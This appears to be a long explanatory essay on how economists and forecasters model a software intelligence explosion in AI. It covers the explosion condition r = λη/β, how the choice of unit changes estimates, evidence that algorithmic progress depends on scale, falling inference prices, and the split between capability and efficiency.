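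In GATE, the share of automated tasks cannot exceed 100%, so once AI can do every task, better software counts only as more AI workers. The model can represent an AI that is twice as good at mathematics as the best mathematician only as a larger number of AIs that match human workers, and these may not be able to do everything the better AI can.

### Whether growth theory can support a forecast

In an online discussion of Davidson's forecast, one reader questioned the growth theory behind it. The reader argued that endogenous growth theory has little empirical support and that the same seemed true of semi-endogenous theory. Semi-endogenous theory also usually assumes exponential population growth, which the reader thought unlikely to continue. The reader concluded that forecasts built on it should count as weak evidence.

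Davidson replied that some of the studies cited against him were about other questions, such as why poor countries catch up with rich ones. He said another criticised a prediction that semi-endogenous theory doesn't make, that policy can permanently change the growth rate. He thought semi-endogenous models fitted the data better than the alternatives, and knew of no better way to predict what research spending would achieve, short of studying where each future improvement might come from. Because the historical relationship might break down, he had also used a wide range of values for the returns to research in his simulations.

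He also offered a more practical argument. Many people who distrust growth models are willing to extrapolate past trends. If research effort keeps growing at its recent rate, a semi-endogenous model gives roughly the same forecast as extrapolation. The two forecasts differ when research effort suddenly grows much faster, and extrapolation is then probably too low.

This is a good reason to prefer the model to a straight line, but it doesn't show that the model gets the size of the acceleration right, since data from steady growth can't separate λ from β. The claim about fit is also more contested than Davidson suggests in his reply, given the conflicting results of Ha and Howitt and of Herzer. The objection about population matters less here because, over a takeoff of a few years, investment and AI account for almost all the growth in research effort in Davidson's model.

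Davidson conceded that leaving data out of his forecast was a significant limitation. Training AI systems requires data, such as text, recordings and practice tasks, as well as computation. He noted that other inputs were doubling every one to three years but the supply of high-quality data was not. The omission could bias the forecast in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can obtain more data.

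He returned to the question in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and concluded that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Part of his argument is that training methods transfer well to new tasks even though trained networks do not. For example, the same learning algorithm mastered both chess and the board game Go, although a network trained on chess is poor at Go. If AI researchers working inside a data centre found an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, it would probably also work for jobs in the outside world.

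If Davidson is right, an important kind of software progress is needing less data, which effective compute doesn't measure directly. If an algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the examples but performs just as many operations, A doesn't change.

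## What the explosion condition assumes about the number (2024–2026)

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, without additional chips. Jones's equation predicts one if better software adds to research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Forecasters usually test this by checking whether r = λ/β exceeds 1. The test works only if A is measured so that it is proportional to the amount of research AI systems can do.

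### Deriving the condition

Suppose AI systems can do all AI research, and a company has a fixed number of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. As in Davidson's model, this number doubles when software efficiency does, so research effort is proportional to A:

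R = cA

Here c is constant because the number of chips is fixed. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

dA/dt = δ · (cA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ > β (equivalently, r > 1), stays constant if r = 1, and gradually slows if r < 1. For the American economy as a whole, r is about 0.3, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures.

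Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Successive doublings then take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, and so on. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

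If the series continued, A would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues regard that as impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips have a limited speed. They do not account for shortages of data or of compute for experiments.

The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated work would make progress less than double. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a λ of 0.6. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months. The data provide little evidence for one value of λ over the other. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 1.41, with a 90% range from 0.29 to 6.0.

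### Changing the unit

For computer chips, β doubled when A measured usefulness instead of the transistor count. The same thing happens whenever someone replaces A with a power of A. Let B = A^k. In percentage terms B grows k times as fast as A, so

growth of B = k · δ · R^λ / B^(β/k)

If B = A^k, B also follows Jones's equation, with the same λ but with β/k in place of β. When B is the square root of A, β rises from 1.01 to 2.02 and λ/β falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The explosion condition then appears to fail, although only the scale used to measure technology has changed.

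The mistake is to keep assuming that research effort is proportional to the index. It was proportional to A, so it must be proportional to B². Let η be the percentage by which AI research labour rises when the index rises by 1%. The general condition is then

r = λη/β > 1

For B, η is 2, so r is 1.40 × 2/2.02 = 1.39, as before. The unit doesn't affect r as long as β and η refer to the same index. The simpler formula λ/β is correct only for an index with η equal to 1.

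Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, write the number of AI researchers as A^c, so their c is η, but they state the condition as λ/β > 1, which is correct only if c = 1. They also consider measuring intelligence instead of efficiency. Intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r, but smarter researchers might be enormously more productive, which would raise it. Including only one of these effects gives the wrong r, and the two cancel exactly if the intelligence scale just relabels the same progress.

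A different η matters when it reflects a fact about AI research rather than just a new label. The table varies only η and holds fixed λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| η | r | Time for nine doublings of A | Growth rate afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 111 months | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 44 months | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 17 months | 11 |
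| 2 | 2.77 | 6 months | about 70,000 |

Progress accelerates only if η is above 0.72. In the last row, A would be doubling every three minutes by the end, so the equation no longer describes anything real. But the first three rows are all believable and range from an explosion to a marked slowdown.

### Training gains and the number of AI workers

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently software runs finished models (inference efficiency). If A measures inference efficiency, η is 1 by definition. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the published estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two measures.

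Davidson and Houlden give a way to convert a gain in training efficiency into a gain in the number of copies the same chips can run. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, with a fixed training budget, developers should scale model size and training data equally. Suppose a better method reaches the old performance with a model half as large. The model needs half as many operations per example and half as many examples, so training takes a quarter of the operations, while running the model takes half. Training efficiency has quadrupled, but the same chips run only twice as many copies, so η is 0.5 (4^0.5 = 2). Other improvements speed up training and running equally, which makes η equal to 1. The threshold of 0.72 is between these two values.

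Davidson and Houlden lower an estimate of 1.4 to about 1 when they count only gains in running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, because some techniques reduce the compute needed to run a finished model but not to train it. For example, developers can store a model's parameters with fewer digits or send easy tasks to a smaller model.

Developers can also use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion to training efficiency, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies, so η is about 2. Their estimate combines a figure of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments with one of about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. A single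 η also treats more copies and better copies as interchangeable. Treating them as separate quantities gives two conditions for an explosion instead of one.

### What the estimates rest on

The main published estimates of r for software are below. The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except in the last row, where Davidson and Houlden set the limits by judgement.

| Source | Field | What A measures | Central r | Range |
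|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a game | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| | Solvers for logic problems | Speed | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| | Linear programming | Speed | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| | The chess program Stockfish | Computing power saved | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Software efficiency | 1.2–1.9 | 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7, 1.1–3.2 |
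| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | Equivalent number of copies | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The measures of A also differ. For reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, Erdil and colleagues measured how much practice the system needs, and practice is a form of data. Ho and Whitfill followed the same general approach, so the averages in Chan and colleagues' example probably mix savings of data with savings of compute.

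For the first four rows, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months, and dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. They combined such figures with a deliberately vague starting assumption that put r anywhere between 0.03 and 37. A single average rate narrowed that range a great deal, but it can't show whether Jones's equation fits the field. The rate for logic solvers is especially rough because it combines Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

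The data for Stockfish are much better and cover more than a decade. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in playing strength into computing power, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. But growth was not steady, and fitting the whole series gives 0.83. Dividing the growth rates, which forecasters often have to do for lack of data, therefore overestimated r by a factor of three.

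The number of authors is also a poor measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill note that residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, are used in modern language models but owe much to computer vision research. A count of language researchers leaves out that work.

They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs. OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, its staff at about 0.85, and training efficiency in language models at about 1.1. They guessed that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, which puts the growth of research input at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year and r at 1.1/1.15 = 0.96. The estimate leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

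Compute's two-thirds share has a larger effect once compute stops growing. If research effort is a Cobb–Douglas function of labour and compute, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This makes η one third, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1, to between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction for compute. They argue that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. As those runs have grown, companies have not been able to run more experiments of that size, even with far more chips. Past progress therefore depended less on growing compute than the totals suggest. The size of this correction alone can determine whether r is above or below 1, and the available data cannot show which size is right.

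### How one estimate reached 1.2

Daniel Eth and Davidson had argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden built on that work and started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They then made five adjustments:

- Doubling it to 2.8, because more efficient training also gives more capable models.
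- Raising it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting.
- Lowering it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- Lowering it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware.
- Lowering it to 1.2 because software would already be closer to its limits by the time AI could automate research.

Each adjustment multiplies the previous figure or subtracts a fraction of it. Without the first adjustment, the result would be 0.6. The prediction that progress accelerates therefore depends on how many extra copies a more capable AI is worth.

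Even when r is 1.2, progress accelerates only slightly. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.3 for λη and 0.25 for β, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. They also assume that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling, about 44 doublings away in the central case. After about seven doublings, r would fall below 1 and progress would start to slow.

They still put the probability that more than three years of AI progress happen within one year at about 60%. Much of this comes from a separate assumption about what happens when AI first replaces human researchers. For each person, 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast take over, and software progress jumps by a factor of 2 to 32, with 8 as the central value. At the central values, this jump matters far more than the feedback that r describes. Chan and colleagues' example has no such jump, so the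 whole tenfold speed-up comes from feedback.

### If the equation has another form

So far the effect of A on its own growth has been a power law, in which each doubling of A changes the growth rate by the same factor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens without this assumption. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β. In Chan and colleagues' example it also comes to 1.39, but this is a coincidence.)

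A power law allows only two kinds of accelerating or steady growth. If the exponent is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and if it is any larger, A becomes infinite on some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord points out that other equations fall between the two. One is

dA/dt = A · log A

The equation dA/dt = A ln A has the solution A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value and t is time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

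The table compares this equation with a power law. A starts at 2 in both columns, and both begin with the same growth rate.

| Years | Power law with exponent 1.39 | A · log A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 168 |
| 3 | 143 | 1.1 million |
| 3.7 | infinite | 1.5 trillion |

The equation without a singularity produces faster growth for almost the whole period. Ruling out a singularity is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could improve over the next few years.

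Measurements over a limited range can't reliably distinguish the two equations. When A is near 13, a 1% rise in A raises A · log A by 1.39%, the same as in the power law. If growth actually follows A · log A, a researcher who measured that response and assumed a power law would wrongly predict a singularity. Ord concludes that no local measurement can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

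The form of the equation also affects how much the unit matters. In a power law, measuring A in thousands instead of ones changes only the constant δ. The same change alters the prediction when the form is A · log A, because log A depends on which state of technology counts as 1. This form makes sense for a number of researchers, which has a natural unit, but an efficiency index set to 1 in an arbitrary year has no natural unit.

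### Time to train a successor

A differential equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. For a singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. For example, generations that take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, are all complete within one year. A then becomes infinite even if each generation adds only 1 to it.

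In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of A takes about two weeks. They note that the largest training runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation doubles A and must take at least a month, nine doublings take 18 months instead of 17, but growth never exceeds 4.5 times its initial rate. With a three-month minimum, nine doublings take 29 months and growth reaches only 1.5 times its initial rate. Growth could exceed these limits if later generations improved A by larger factors.

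Davidson and Houlden considered the time needed for retraining and found that it hardly changed their results. In that version of their model, developers use some of the gains in software to shorten training, so training time halves whenever the speed of progress doubles. The probability of fitting three years of progress into one year stayed between 56% and 57%. But this version has no minimum training time, and Ord thinks there very likely is one.

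Chan and colleagues mention that developers may be able to avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an already trained model, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord observes that the fastest cycles, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He expects growth to accelerate while generation times fall, then to settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally to level off. He adds that such growth could still be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

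### How good a unit compute is

Some predictions hold even if A is on the wrong scale. Ord shows that if A becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so either scale can be used to test whether the equation has a singularity. But the choice of scale does affect whether growth is accelerating. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength. A program that gains 100 rating points a year improves steadily on the rating scale, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by 78% a year.

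Measuring progress on a scale with an upper limit can remove the singularity altogether. If A is the average number of tasks that a system completes between failures, A can rise without limit while the share of tasks completed correctly only approaches 100%. Ord thinks effective compute could behave similarly, because even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at work whose quality nobody can score reliably. Effective compute could then become infinite while AI remained worse than people at some intellectual tasks.

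Forecasters need a cardinal measure to predict when an explosion would happen or how fast it would be. When new software lets the same AI system do a research task with fewer operations, compute is a better unit for that progress than economists have for TFP, because computer scientists can count the operations. TFP depends on the prices and quality adjustments that statisticians choose.

This advantage lasts only while the system stays the same. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of the 2019 model GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. When a new system can do research that the old one couldn't, forecasters need an exchange rate for how many more researchers a better researcher is worth, much as statisticians need prices to compare a laptop with a loaf of bread. Counting operations doesn't provide that rate. Davidson and Houlden had to choose one, using two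 kinds of evidence. Their final r would be about 1.0 with the rate from machine learning experiments and 1.5 with the rate from human productivity.

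## Is there one efficiency multiplier? Evidence from training and running models (2024–2026)

Counting operations shows how much compute a new method saves on one system. Effective compute rests on a stronger assumption, because it multiplies every operation a developer can buy by the same number, A. Under this assumption, a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model must also halve the compute needed to train one a million times larger. Researchers have tested this by retraining old designs alongside new ones, and price data on finished models provide some further evidence.

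### When a single multiplier exists

For effective compute to exist, performance must depend only on the product A·C, where C is physical compute. If new software doubles A, it must reach with 10^20 operations the performance that the old software reached with 2 × 10^20, and with 10^26 what the old software reached with 2 × 10^26. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new curve is the old one shifted to the left. Economists call such software factor-augmenting.

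*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a function, f(C), the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a result that the old method reaches with compute C. A single multiplier exists only if f(C) is the same for every C. If the old method stops improving at a level that the new one exceeds, f has no finite value beyond that level.

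Suppose a model's error after C operations is C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one. To match the new method, the old method needs C^1.2 operations, because (C^1.2)^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06). It therefore needs C^1.2 / C = C^0.2 times as many operations, which is about 4 times as many when the new method uses 10^3, 16 times at 10^6 and 63 times at 10^9. An analyst who tested both methods at 10^3 would set A to 4 and underestimate the new method's advantage at every larger scale.

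Computer scientists know this pattern from matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the operations in training a neural network. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two tables takes at least eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). If a program applies his method to blocks within blocks, it saves another eighth each time n doubles, so the saving grows from 1.14-fold for n = 2 to 3.8-fold for n = 1,024.

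In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Compared with n³, this saves a factor of n^0.75, which is about 180 for n = 1,000 and 32,000 for n = 1,000,000.

These figures ignore constant factors, which can be large. If the new method had a constant factor of 1,000, it would be slower than the school method for n below 10,000 and faster above. The ranking of the two methods would then depend on the size of the problem, so A would fail even as an ordinal measure.

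### One trend fitted to 231 models

The best-known estimate of software progress in language models assumes a single trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text. It measured each model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

In their equation, one part of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and another shrinks as the amount of training text, D, grows. Better software multiplies N by a and D by b. These two multipliers can combine into one. With the new software, a developer can use N/a parameters and D/b text and get the same loss as before. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of a × b. If a = 2 and b = 8, the developer needs one-sixteenth as much compute at every scale.

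This works only while developers can choose N and D freely. If they run out of text, a and b matter separately. They also matter separately for the cost of running a finished model, which depends on N and so falls only when a rises. Ho and colleagues attributed 29% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2018 one to better use of data and only 4% to better use of parameters. (Their method counts better data as better use of data.)

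Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. They pointed out that they never observed a gain even half that large in their data, and that recent innovations might do little for very small models.

They had also tried equations in which the exponents change over time, so that the saving depends on scale. These predicted the data almost as well as the preferred equation. Developers adopted better software and larger budgets in the same years, so the effects of the two are hard to separate with historical data, though experiments can separate them.

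### Training old and new designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of small language models, LSTMs and transformers. LSTMs, which were standard before 2017, read text one piece at a time. Transformers, introduced that year, process many pieces at once, and nearly all later language models use them. The researchers varied the size of each kind and measured how the loss fell as compute grew, after subtracting 1.9, the lowest loss any model could reach.

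The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. Ten times the compute therefore cut it by 14% for LSTMs and 19% for transformers. This small difference in slope has a large effect on how much compute the transformer saves. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77-fold.

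The researchers then looked at smaller changes, such as how a transformer represents word order. Most saved less than a factor of two in compute. Reversing four of these changes together moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so they do act almost like a constant multiplier.

However, the four changes together saved only 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying their separately measured savings. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its parts no longer fit together, so a test that swaps only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

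Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Does the saving depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 | Yes |
| Later changes to the transformer | 1.3 | Hardly |
| Mixture of experts (using only part of the network for each piece of text) | 2 | Assumed not to |

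The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second row reflects DeepMind's 2022 correction to the 2020 advice to spend most additional compute on larger models. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues implies that this correction barely reduced the compute needed at 10^18 operations but reduced it about 18-fold at 10^24.

The total is a rough estimate. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with curves that match the experiments at 10^16 operations. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might reduce the gap. The study also leaves out changes in data and everything after 2023, including the reinforcement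 learning behind recent reasoning models.

The conclusion that most progress depends on scale is better supported than the estimate of total progress. The study may even understate how much progress depends on scale, because it treats the gain from mixture of experts as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimated this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for large models and found that it grows with compute.

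### Progress compared with what

If savings grow with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old method serves as the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no improvements to the software. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

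Part of the measured rise in A is then an effect of rising C. Hernandez and Brown wrote in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains from hardware and software multiply, which is true only if neither gain changes the other. Here, buying more chips increases the existing software's measured advantage over the old software.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare output across decades, and statisticians handle it by linking comparisons between neighbouring years. A forecaster could do the same for software by measuring each new method against its predecessor at the budgets of the time. Using the figures above, the 2017 transformer would count as a roughly 60-fold gain, its advantage when it appeared, instead of 352-fold. The total gain by 2023 would be 500- to 600-fold, about a sixth of 3,360.

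Davidson and Cotra measured effective compute in operations with 2020 software, which already used transformers, so this problem affects their unit less than it would affect one based on 2012 software.

### What it costs to run a model

Prices provide indirect evidence about inference efficiency, which experiments on training don't measure. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI chose levels of performance on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. For each level, they found the cheapest model at each date that did at least as well. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a model that beat its score on those questions cost $0.12.

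They fitted trends to such series and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50-fold. The data contain only 36 distinct prices, and the researchers accepted trends based on as few as four. They excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, because their price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer.

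*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this last problem by calculating the cost of completing a whole benchmark. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and included 93 models for the largest benchmark. The analysis focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering the range was 0.7 to 32, so the data are also consistent with rising costs.

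A falling price can reflect cheaper chips or thinner profit margins as well as better software. To reduce the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. They also removed the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, which left a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. This estimate depends on which models they count. With all open-weight models included, the same calculation for the science questions shows no progress.

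The overall price-based rate is close to the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools the price-based estimate with three from training and gets a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The similar averages give some support to using one multiplier for both training and running models, although the price data begin only after Ho and colleagues' data end.

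The averages combine very different rates, though. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If one multiplier applied to all models, both costs would have fallen at the same rate.

This gap has other possible explanations. The first company to reach a new level can charge a high price until others catch up, and its first model may waste a lot of compute. Models with top scores are also more recent, and Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell faster after January 2024 even for levels that AI had reached earlier. A single multiplier that began growing faster could produce some of this pattern. But the newer price data cover only 20 months, so a general speed-up would have to be extremely sharp to explain an 18-fold difference.

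Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run more copies of a model as good as last year's best, but fewer copies of this year's best.

### When the chips are fixed

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold physical compute constant, but they use rates of progress from years when the largest training budgets grew about fourfold a year. Forethought estimates the effect of rising budgets using figures from an earlier version of the training study. With budgets rising as they actually did, efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For training runs held at 10^18 operations, it grew 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

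Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. Without it, the later changes in the table give a gain of only about 2.7-fold at 10^18 operations, or one doubling about every four years over the six years to 2023. Adding Gundlach and colleagues' highest estimates for better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.7-fold) raises the gain to about 13-fold, or a doubling every 19 months. Estimates of r that use the rate from years when budgets were rising are therefore probably too high for a world with fixed compute.

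Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, progress at 10^18 operations is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^27 or 10^32. A company that stopped adding chips when it already had a very large amount of compute might still have many such methods to discover. So far there is no evidence about how many such methods remain.

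Finding these methods may also take large experiments. A method that cuts compute use 100-fold at the largest scale might save nothing in a small test, or even perform worse than the method it replaces. As compute budgets grow, its advantage becomes obvious even to researchers who implement it badly. With a fixed number of chips, a company could run only a few experiments near its largest scale, however many AI researchers it had.

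Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether small experiments show what works at the frontier. Such experiments may reveal little, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might learn to do this better. The training study illustrates both possibilities, since its small models were enough to detect a difference in slope but not to measure the effect of that difference at large scale to within a factor of ten.

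Scale-dependence also matters for proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought points out that if much of this fall depends on growing budgets, the cap would remain effective for longer than the trend implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. If budgets keep growing, however, restrictions on research would be less effective, because the best methods would become easier to notice.

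### Keeping one multiplier over short ranges

A single multiplier can still be a good approximation when compute changes little. If the saving grows as C^0.2, doubling compute raises it by 15%, and a hundredfold increase raises it 2.5-fold. A 2.5-fold change is small compared with the 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's forecast, and with the uncertainty about the size of that gap.

The approximation is even better for most changes since 2017. The exponents of the early and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close that the saving would change only about 1.7-fold across a 100,000-fold range of compute. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, it would change nearly 90-fold over the same range. Whitfill and colleagues also found similar slopes in the two transformer families they compared.

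Holding compute fixed removes part of the problem, since a developer can measure the saving at its own budget. But the developer's chips run many jobs, from small experiments to the largest training run, and a new method may help some more than others. Developers with large budgets also have a reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, much as companies in Acemoglu's theory develop technology for an abundant input. A forecaster who uses one multiplier is therefore assuming that no change as large as the transformer will happen during the forecast period. This is a strong assumption for an intelligence explosion, in which millions of AI researchers would be looking for such a change.

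## Capability and efficiency as separate quantities (2025–2026)

Even if one multiplier perfectly described the cost of running AI, it might not describe how much research the AI could do. Jones's equation treats all research effort as a single quantity, R, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The duplication parameter λ doesn't prevent this, because it lowers the value of each extra student but never to zero.

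If that is implausible for students, it is also implausible for copies of a weak AI. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, had already made a similar distinction in a model of research in any field. (He is not the Charles Jones of the ideas production function.) In his model, if machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 10% better at their tasks speeds up progress by about 2%. The gain shrinks as the machines improve, because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them. He took improvements in AI as given, whereas in Tadepalli's model, research improves the AI that does the research.

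### A ceiling set by human work

The model has L human researchers and a fixed stock of chips that run copies of the best AI. People can do every research task, but AI can do only a share α of them. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work one unit of compute does, so the chips' Z units of compute supply the labour of X = νZ researchers.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, as in Davidson's model. For example, if AI writes code and people decide which experiments to run, more code can't make up for too few good decisions.

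Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited. The automated tasks no longer hold anything back, and people concentrate on the remaining share, 1−α. Research output then approaches a ceiling of

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from GATE, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do half of all tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times what the researchers would produce without AI. A factor of 2 comes from people concentrating on half of the tasks, and a factor of about 3 from having the other half in unlimited supply. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times. (Davidson's eightfold limit follows from the same formula with σ = 2/3.)

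The table applies the model to limited amounts of AI labour. Each entry is research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
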